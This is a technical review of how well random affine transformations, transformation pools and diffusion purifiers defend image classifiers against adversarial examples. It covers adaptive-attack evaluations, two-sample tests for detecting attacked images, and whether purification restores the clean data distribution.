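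The defence was tested on 100 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 classified correctly, using only targeted attacks. The first four results, in per cent, are for static attacks. L-BFGS is an early optimisation attack.

| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, random affine map |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42 | 61 |
| I-FGSM | 2 | 85 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 6 | 78 |
| L-BFGS | 0 | 96 |
| Adaptive attack, 50 rounds | not given | about 80 |

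Accuracy on clean images was 98%. If the adaptive result were reliable, it would strongly support affine defences, because the attacker knew about the random transformation and still never produced the chosen label.

The adaptive test is doubtful because the adaptive attack left about 80% accuracy, while the one-step FGSM attack, which didn't take the defence into account, left 61%. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the FGSM images, which are within the limits that Zeng and colleagues allow, so accuracy against the best adaptive attacker can't be above 61% on these images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists better results from attackers who know less as a warning sign that the stronger attack isn't working properly.

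The adaptive attack probably failed because it used the wrong gradient. It applied the transformation when classifying the image, but computed the gradient as if the image hadn't changed. That approximation is reasonable for a filter that leaves every object in place, but this defence can shift an object in a 299-pixel image by almost 48 pixels. The attack would then assign each part of the gradient to the wrong place. Zeng and colleagues attribute the result to the large difference between the image before and after the transformation. But an attacker doesn't need the approximation, because the gradient of an affine map can be computed exactly.

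Zeng and colleagues don't report testing the defence against attacks that use expectation over transformation or exact gradients. Such an attack would very likely break it, since PGD with exact gradients defeated the much wider random rotations that Gao and colleagues studied.

### BaRT and larger pools of transformations

A defender can make attacks harder by using many kinds of transformation. In 2019, Raff and colleagues introduced BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), which applies a random selection of transformations from a large pool in random order. They reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences.

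*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) found that the original test of BaRT was too weak. Some operations in the pool, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient, so BaRT's designers trained small neural networks to imitate the operations and used those networks' gradients in the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT, because its designers could not release the code, and tested it on Imagenette using expectation over transformation with 40 PGD steps and a limit of 16/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent for nearly the full pool and for the part of it with exact gradients.

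| Gradients used by the attack | 26 operations | 21 operations with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| From imitation networks | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Treating every operation as no change | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.2 | 26.1 |

Better gradients alone cut the accuracy of the full defence from 52.3% to 25.2%. Attacks that used the imitation networks did worse than attacks that ignored the operations. Sitawarin and colleagues think this is partly because each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away. Cropping a 224-pixel image can move its contents much further than that, so such a network can't reproduce the crop. Geometric operations were therefore among those the original test handled badly, even though their exact gradients are easy to compute.

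BaRT might have failed because its operations were poorly chosen, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the best defence of this type. They started from 33 transformations, tuned the strength and frequency of each with an automated search, and averaged the classifier's probabilities over many random draws. They then compared three attacks, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for Imagenette.

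| Attack on the tuned defence | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 89.0 |
| AutoAttack | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Standard expectation over transformation | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| Attack by Sitawarin and colleagues | 29.9 | 6.3 |

On Imagenette, the tuned defence looked excellent against the standard attack but almost useless against the new one. The new attack uses no more information about the defence, but it handles noisy gradients better, and these gradients vary a great deal when each draw applies a different chain of operations. To build it, Sitawarin and colleagues changed the loss function, the way gradients pass through the network, and the method for combining successive steps. Together, these changes reduced accuracy to 6.3%, while using only some of them left it at 23% or 51%.

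AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks, did even worse than the standard attack. It usually stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. Against a random defence, that mistake may come from an unlucky random draw, and the classifier may be correct on the next try with the same image. A defender who relied on AutoAttack would have overestimated accuracy on Imagenette by 79 points.

These results provide little evidence about affine maps in particular, because only five of the 33 transformations are geometric. The others include noise, blurring, colour changes, edge detection, compression and artistic effects. An affine defence draws on a much narrower range of transformations, so an attacker should find it easier to sample. The results were less bad on CIFAR-10, where the tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy and an undefended network had none.

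### The attacker's costs

Randomness does make attacks require more computation when the pool of transformations is large. The attack by Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, whereas ten PGD steps come close to the best known result on ordinary networks. Each step also averages gradients over several random draws, so with ten draws per step, attacking one image takes over 10,000 gradient computations.

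Attackers need much less extra computation when the defence uses only affine maps. Gao and colleagues needed only 50 gradient computations per image to defeat random rotation. Xiang and colleagues needed 56,580 seconds to make 1,000 adversarial images with expectation over transformation, but only 566 seconds with their combination of DIM and the affine-invariant method. The faster method took about half a second per image on a single graphics card from 2017.

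Randomness can also help an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, since each submission gets a new random transformation and one mistake by the classifier may be enough. Sitawarin and colleagues consider this setting perhaps more realistic for some systems, but their attack aims for the lowest average accuracy, and they leave the problem of repeated submissions open.

### Adding adversarial training

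Random transformations might also work better alongside adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images. When Sitawarin and colleagues added this training to their tuned defence, accuracy under their attack rose from 29.9% to 41.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 6.3% to 8.7% on Imagenette. They blame the weak training attacks, which had 50 steps because 1,000 would have taken too much computing. Adversarial training without random transformations did better on both datasets, at 45.3% and 37.1%. Its clean accuracy was about the same on CIFAR-10 but about ten points lower on Imagenette.

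Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, had more success with a fixed set of transformations. Their classifier averages its predictions over eight crops of each CIFAR-10 image, and they train it on perturbations that raise the loss summed over all the crops. Under seven-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, accuracy was 54.4%, compared with 49.7% for ordinary adversarial training. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 93.2% to 95.7%. Rotations of up to 4 degrees helped about as much as crops, but those of up to 30 degrees helped little on CIFAR-10.

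Nearly all of this robustness comes from the training. Averaging over the same crops without that training left only 13.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, and 0.0% under a closely related attack. The trained classifier was almost as robust when it used a single crop (between 52.6% and 54.1%) as when it averaged all eight. The kind of training also matters. When Yao and colleagues trained the MNIST classifier on attacks against one crop at a time, it was only about as robust as a classifier given ordinary adversarial training. The transformations helped mainly by producing harder training examples, rather than by correcting images at test time.

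### Attackers who don't know the defence

The best argument for affine correction is that many real attackers may use only static attacks. Guo and colleagues state that most practical attackers don't have direct access to the model, but they give no data. Although the learned corrector of Li and colleagues scored almost zero under adaptive PGD, it did very well against static attacks.

This argument is hard to reconcile with another that Guo and colleagues make. They criticise defences that assume a particular kind of attacker for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should remain secure even when the adversary knows how it works. An affine defence that protects only against static attackers also violates the principle.

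The argument also assumes that attackers without access to the defence will use perturbations that break when the image is moved, which is often false. An attacker who can't see the target model usually computes the perturbation on a different network, called a surrogate, and hopes that it transfers to the target. Perturbations transfer better when the attacker transforms the image during the calculation, because they then depend less on the details of the surrogate. DIM works this way, and its images still fooled Inception-v3 about 95% of the time after a 30-degree rotation. An attacker trying only to fool an unknown model may therefore defeat an affine defence without intending to.

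*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) extends this approach from affine maps to perspective maps, which have eight parameters instead of six. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the attack images fooled ConViT, a vision transformer, 13.7% of the time when no transformation was used during the attack, 41.3% with affine maps and 49.3% with perspective maps. More flexible distortions did worse than affine maps. Across eight networks, including the surrogate, perspective maps had an average success rate of 80.7%. Removing the two extra parameters, which makes the maps affine, lowered the average to 77.0%, so affine maps provide most of the benefit.

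Mixing perspective maps with simpler ones raised the average success rate to 82.9%. The mixed attack succeeded on 74.2% of images against HGD, the denoiser that Li and colleagues used for comparison, and averaged 42.9% over twelve set-ups with various defences. It takes about 0.7 seconds per image. GPT-4o failed to name the main object in 58 of 100 test images.

Liang and colleagues measured transfer between models using digital images. Despite the attack's name, they didn't test whether the finished images stay adversarial when the viewpoint changes, and none of the twelve set-ups is a purely affine defence. The DIM results are more direct evidence that perturbations made for transfer can also survive rotation.

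## Is the clean distribution the right target?

Affine corrections fail against attackers who prepare for them, but they might still return ordinary adversarial images to the clean distribution, as Li and colleagues propose. Checking this requires a way to compare a set of corrected images with a set of clean ones. Even if the two distributions matched, the correction might not be useful, because the classifier could still mislabel the corrected images.

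### Comparing two sets of images

A two-sample test takes a set of clean images and a set of suspect ones, and asks whether the same distribution could have produced both. Work on adversarial images mostly uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function $k(a, b)$ that measures how similar two images are:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a, a') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a, b) + \mathbb{E}\,k(b, b'),$$

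where $a$ and $a'$ are random clean images and $b$ and $b'$ are random suspect ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a suitable kernel, the result is zero only in that case.

An MMD estimated from finite samples is never exactly zero, so the test pools all the images, repeatedly splits them into two random groups, and recomputes the MMD each time. It detects a difference if the original MMD is larger than 95% of the recomputed values.

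*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* applied the test to MNIST with a Gaussian kernel, which measures similarity as falling smoothly with the pixel distance between two images. Fifty FGSM images with a step of 0.275 were enough for the test to detect a difference in all 200 repetitions. For an attack that changed only about 20 pixels per digit, the test needed 100 images, or 50 when it compared digits class by class.

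*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that the same test failed to detect Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR, a set of colour photographs, even with all 10,000 test images. This is probably because the Gaussian kernel compares raw pixels. An attack limited to 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74, while two unrelated photographs are typically about ten times as far apart, so the perturbation barely changes the similarities that the test averages.

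*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the failure and fixed it with a different kernel. The new kernel multiplies the pixel similarity by a second similarity, computed from the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer, and is tuned to make the test as sensitive as possible. The paper also replaces the shuffling with a procedure that allows for dependence between attacked images, such as several made from one photograph. With sets of 500 images and a limit of 8/255, the new test was the most sensitive of those compared for each of the six attacks. It also worked when the features came from a different network than the one under attack.

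Attackers could not easily evade the test. When Gao and colleagues optimised images to fool both the classifier and a fixed version of the test's kernel, only 61% fooled the classifier, and the test still detected them.

The two kernels give different results on the same attacked photographs, and a defender could pass the pixel test on CIFAR-10 without correcting the images. Passing one such test is therefore weak evidence that the images have returned to the clean distribution.

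### What a test would find on corrected images

Li and colleagues don't report a two-sample test on their corrected images. No one seems to have published such a test for any affine correction, although that is hard to establish. The closest available evidence comes from the MNIST study, which also measured how far simple changes move clean digits from the clean set. The energy distance in the last column is a related statistic that uses no kernel.

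| Change to the digits | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| FGSM, step 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
| FGSM, step 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 1.021 | 128.5 |

Mirroring clean digits moves them slightly farther from the clean set in MMD than a weak FGSM attack does, and blurring them moves them farther than a strong attack does. Both changes are much smaller than either attack in energy distance. (The paper's text says the opposite about blurring, that it mainly raises the energy distance.) An affine map could therefore remove the attack completely and still fail the MMD test because the map itself changed the digit.

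Accuracy provides another check, and it requires no new experiment. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is at least as large as the difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. For images paired with their true labels, one such event is "the classifier is right", so the distance is at least as large as the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{TV} \geq \left|\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on corrected images}\right|.$$

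On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 93.5% on clean images and 23.4% on PGD-10 images after one random map, so the mapped images are at least 0.70 from the clean distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. With the spatial transformer network (STN) alone, accuracy is 64.2% and the distance is at least 0.29. With the full defense transformer, accuracy is 91.1% and the distance is at least 0.02. The real distance can be far above this minimum, so the result is compatible with nearly complete restoration but also with none.

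The maps themselves cause part of the distance. Clean images score 37.0% after a random map, so by the same bound they are then at least 0.57 from the clean distribution. Blur, black borders and unusual poses all set them apart. A defender could fill the borders by reflecting the picture, but reflected edges are unusual too. The maps that do the least damage, such as mirroring a photograph, are close to symmetries of the clean distribution. An exact symmetry leaves an attacked image exactly as far from the clean images as before.

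### Matching the images but not the classes

Suppose a defence replaces every input with a clean image drawn at random from the whole dataset. Its output follows the clean distribution exactly. But the replacement has nothing to do with the input, so with ten equally common classes, the classifier gives the input's true label only 10% of the time, however accurate it is on clean images.

This is why distribution restoration has to hold for each class separately. If $f$ is the correction, then for every class $c$ and every set of images $B$,

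$$P\left(f(\tilde{x}) \in B \mid y = c\right) = P\left(x \in B \mid y = c\right).$$

If corrected images paired with the inputs' labels have the same distribution as clean images paired with their labels, the classifier is exactly as accurate on corrected images as on clean ones. Replacing each input with a random clean image falls far short of this. The total variation distance from clean data is then zero for images alone but 0.9 for images paired with the inputs' labels, because nine out of ten substitutes belong to the wrong class.

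The best theoretical argument for matching distributions comes from Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*. They prove, for two classes, that

$$\text{error on attacked images} \leq \text{error on clean images} + d,$$

where $d$ is twice the total variation distance between the two sets of images. (Half of $d$ would be enough, by the same reasoning as for the accuracy bound.) An attacker who tries to escape detection by making $d$ small therefore also limits the damage, which fits the weaker attacks on the test by Gao and colleagues.

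The theorem assumes that an attack never changes an image's true label. This is reasonable for small perturbations, but a correction can change the label. For example, random substitution may replace an image of a cat with one of a dog, which the classifier then correctly labels "dog". This counts as a success under the theorem, even though the person who submitted the cat image gets the wrong answer.

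Total variation is also hard to estimate from samples, so Zhang and colleagues use MMD in practice. Their defence, DDAD, trains a U-Net to minimise the MMD between denoised and clean images plus a classification loss. The classification loss matters because the MMD is computed over all classes together and doesn't penalise turning cats into dogs. In use, DDAD tests incoming images in batches of 100 and denoises a batch only if its MMD from clean images is above a threshold.

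Testing images in batches increases statistical power but also creates a weakness. When Zhang and colleagues mixed attacked images with clean ones, accuracy fell from over 90% to about 80% as the attacked share rose towards 30%, because the test often accepted the whole batch as clean. An attacker who can hide a few images among many clean ones may therefore avoid the denoiser.

### Errors inside the clean distribution

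Even perfect restoration would leave some errors. The CIFAR-10 classifier gets 6.5% of clean images wrong, so it would also get 6.5% of perfectly restored images wrong. An attacker who can choose the input could look for clean images that the classifier gets wrong, and restoration wouldn't help because those images are already clean.

These errors can also be close to most correctly classified images. Suppose each data point consists of 3,072 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the classifier is wrong whenever the first number exceeds 2.33, which happens for 1% of points. A typical point has length $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, but moving it by only about 2.33, or 4% of its length, is enough to cause an error. The moved point still resembles ordinary data, since 1% of points have a first number at least that large.

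By a classical result about normal distributions, any other error set of the same probability would be at least as close on average. Photographs aren't normally distributed, so the figures don't apply to them directly, but the figures do show that a low error rate is compatible with nearby errors.

A large set of these attacked points would still fail a two-sample test, because nearly all of them would have a first number of about 2.33. An adversarial image can therefore be plausible as a clean image even when the distribution of adversarial images differs from the clean distribution. A defender who receives one image at a time and moves it to the nearest plausible image would leave such an attack in place.

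### Changes that alter the true label

Rotation can also change the correct answer. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a 6 so that a classifier reads it as an 8, and the defender turns the image upside down. If the rotation disrupts the attack, the result may look like a 9 to anyone and fit the distribution of clean 9s, even though the original digit was a 6. Mirroring can similarly change the meaning of a traffic sign by making its arrow point the other way.

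Tilting a photograph of an animal or vehicle usually doesn't change its label. With digits, letters and signs it can, so the defender needs to know which transformations preserve the label. That knowledge has to come from the task, because the distribution of images doesn't contain it. A test of the corrected images alone would count an upside-down 6 as a success, because it looks like a clean 9.

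Pixel changes can also alter the true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied images whose meaning changes while the classifier's answer stays the same. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they looked for the nearest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original while limiting how much any pixel could change. They asked 40 people to label the results.

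With a limit of 0.3, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 21% of the digits. With a limit of 0.4, that share was 37% for automatically altered digits and 88% for digits that one of the researchers edited by hand. One classifier was proven to keep the right answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. Its answers did stay the same, but they matched the people's labels on only 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones.

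If an attack changes an image of a 3 so that people see a 5, returning it to the original 3 would be a mistake. The correction would still count as perfect image recovery, and also as label restoration, since papers usually compare the classifier's prediction with the original label.

This is mainly a concern for large perturbations. At 8/255, a photograph of a cat nearly always still shows a cat. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which 25/255 was enough to fool people on CIFAR-10, and a 16/255 pattern that made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. Several attacks on affine defences use limits of 16/255.

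A better distance might avoid the problem if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Given this distance and one labelled example of each class, a defender could classify every image correctly by choosing the nearest example, and so wouldn't need the original classifier.

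### Purification with generative models

Adversarial purification aims at the clean distribution more directly than affine maps do. A generative model, trained to produce realistic images, makes the input more plausible before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Stochastic Security* (2020) does this with an energy-based model, a network whose output is low for natural images and high for unnatural ones. Nie and colleagues' DiffPure (2022) uses a diffusion model. It adds a chosen amount of random noise to the image in small steps, and then a trained network removes the noise step by step.

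The added noise hides both the perturbation and the object. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a theorem from the DiffPure paper that the clean and attacked distributions become more alike as noise is added, and infers that the difference grows again as the noise is removed. That is true of the noisy distributions taken in reverse order, but not of a purifier's output. A purifier applies the same random procedure to clean and attacked images, which cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart.

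The theorem therefore implies that purified attacked cat images resemble purified clean ones, but not that they resemble the original clean images, because the denoiser may turn a very noisy cat into something else. With the maximum amount of noise, nothing of the input is left, and the model produces a random realistic image. This is random substitution again, with 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The noise must be strong enough to hide the attack but weak enough to preserve the cat.

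The same rule applies to a fixed affine map. It can make attacked and clean images harder to tell apart, for instance by blurring both, but the attacked images are then being compared with transformed clean images, not the originals. No second stage returns the result to the original distribution.

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured how far purified images are from the originals. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at 8/255 and purified them with a standard diffusion model. Purification increased the average Euclidean distance to the original from 1.08 to 3.64 and the largest pixel change from 0.031 to 0.316. It lowered a measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1, from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance grew for every attack and sampling method they tried, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so purification does not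 recover the original image.

The defense brought the set of attacked images closer to the clean set, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the averages and spreads of image features. But when Yuezhang and Wei varied the method and the amount of noise, a smaller distance did not consistently come with higher accuracy under attack. This is unsurprising, because the measure ignores classes. Replacing each attacked image with a random clean one would produce an excellent score.

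Their own explanation is that the purifier compresses its inputs. When the random noise is fixed, it sends all slightly different versions of one photograph to nearly the same output. A cloud of perturbed images with a radius of 1.00 shrinks to a radius of 0.24. The centre of the new cloud is usually still a recognisable cat, though not the original photograph, and the perturbation is now too small to change the label.

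How much a purifier shrinks perturbations predicts its accuracy under attack well. With the noise fixed, a purifier that shrank perturbations to 23% of their original length kept 23.7% accuracy, and one that shrank them to 20% kept 35.3%. When perturbations were shrunk only to around half their length, accuracy was below 1%.

This gives a rough way to compare purification with affine maps. A half-pixel shift on both axes halves the length of a random perturbation, and an average sub-pixel shift leaves about two thirds of it. If the same relationship holds, interpolation alone would leave less than 1% accuracy against an attacker who knows the map, which agrees with the near-total failures of affine defences under adaptive attack. Even this estimate may be too high, because such an attacker can choose a smooth perturbation that interpolation hardly weakens.

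Yuezhang and Wei's analysis implies that diffusion models shrink changes that lead away from natural images but largely preserve changes that lead from one natural image to another. A purifier would therefore leave an adversarial change mostly intact if the altered image is still within the clean distribution.

### How robust purifiers are now

Purification is much more robust than affine correction under adaptive attack, but estimates of its robustness vary widely with the test. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Most of the figures come from Zhang and colleagues, but DiffPure's original result and the last two rows come from Yuezhang and Wei. Lee and Kim (2023) re-evaluated DiffPure using PGD with exact gradients averaged over many draws of the noise, and also proposed their own purifier.

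| Defence and test | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, original test | not given | 70.6 |
| DiffPure, Lee and Kim's test | 90.1 | 46.8 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.2 | 55.8 |
| DDAD | 94.2 | 67.5 |
| Adversarial training, no purifier | 87.5 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion model, noise unknown to attacker | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| Diffusion model, noise known to attacker | 85.8 | 23.7 |

DiffPure lost 24 points of accuracy when Lee and Kim changed the attack. The last two rows suggest that much of its remaining accuracy came from randomness. Averaging over the noise gives the attacker a direction that is only weakly correlated (0.17) with the best attack on any particular draw of the noise. When the attacker knows the draw, accuracy falls to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and to 29.5% on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

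Attackers usually can't know the noise in advance, so 23.7% is a pessimistic figure for a deployed system. But it better measures what the purifier does to the image, because it excludes protection that comes only from the attacker's uncertainty.

DDAD has the highest accuracy of the purifiers under an averaged adaptive attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, it scores 53.9%, compared with 38.7% for DiffPure. But Zhang and colleagues designed the attack themselves, and all their figures depend on batches of 100. Unlike DiffPure, DDAD also needs adversarial examples to train its denoiser.

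Evaluation is still a problem. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion purifiers and that PGD with averaging is more effective, but it uses a full-gradient version of AutoAttack to allow comparison with adversarial training. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), earlier work on diffusion purifiers hadn't explicitly studied whether the realism of their output contributes to robustness.

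Aiming for typical images can also harm unusual clean ones. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) notes that diffusion models tend to produce images similar to their training data, so a purifier may spoil an unfamiliar picture that the classifier would have got right. These models are usually trained without rotated pictures, to keep their output natural. A purifier placed after a rotation might therefore correct the tilt and change the object in the process.

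### When the target works

There is a simple case in which returning to the clean data does guarantee the correct class. Suppose clean images of different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and the attacker may move an image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $c$ be the clean image nearest to the attacked image $\tilde{x}$. Since $x$ is itself a clean image within $\varepsilon$ of $\tilde{x}$, $c$ must be at least as close, and therefore

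$$\|x - c\| \leq \|x - \tilde{x}\| + \|\tilde{x} - c\| \leq 2\varepsilon.$$

So $c$ belongs to the same class as $x$. This target is attractive because a defender who could find $c$ would get an image of the right class whatever the attacker did within the limit, without needing to know the attack or the classifier's weaknesses. Adversarial training against one kind of perturbation, by contrast, often makes a classifier less robust to other kinds.

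The guarantee has three requirements. The classes must be far enough apart. MNIST doesn't meet this requirement at a limit of 0.3 if the altered digits that people relabelled count as possible clean digits. The defender must be able to find the nearest clean image, which requires an extremely good model of the data. The classifier must be right about $c$, but an attacker might steer the image towards a nearby clean picture that the classifier misclassifies.

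Finding a nearby clean image is also different from staying close to the attacked one. *NADD* (2026) requires a purified image to keep the original's class, but observes that keeping it too close to the attacked input can reconstruct the perturbation. It proposes keeping the output in a ring around the input, far enough away to remove the perturbation but close enough to preserve the object. An affine map has no similar control, because its six parameters move the object and the perturbation together.

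The claim that purification needs no model of the attack also has limits. *NAPPure* (2025) argues that standard purifiers address only perturbations added to the image, which excludes deformations such as stAdv's. stAdv is also the attack on which the STN alone did best relative to HGD, at least when the attacker didn't know the defence.
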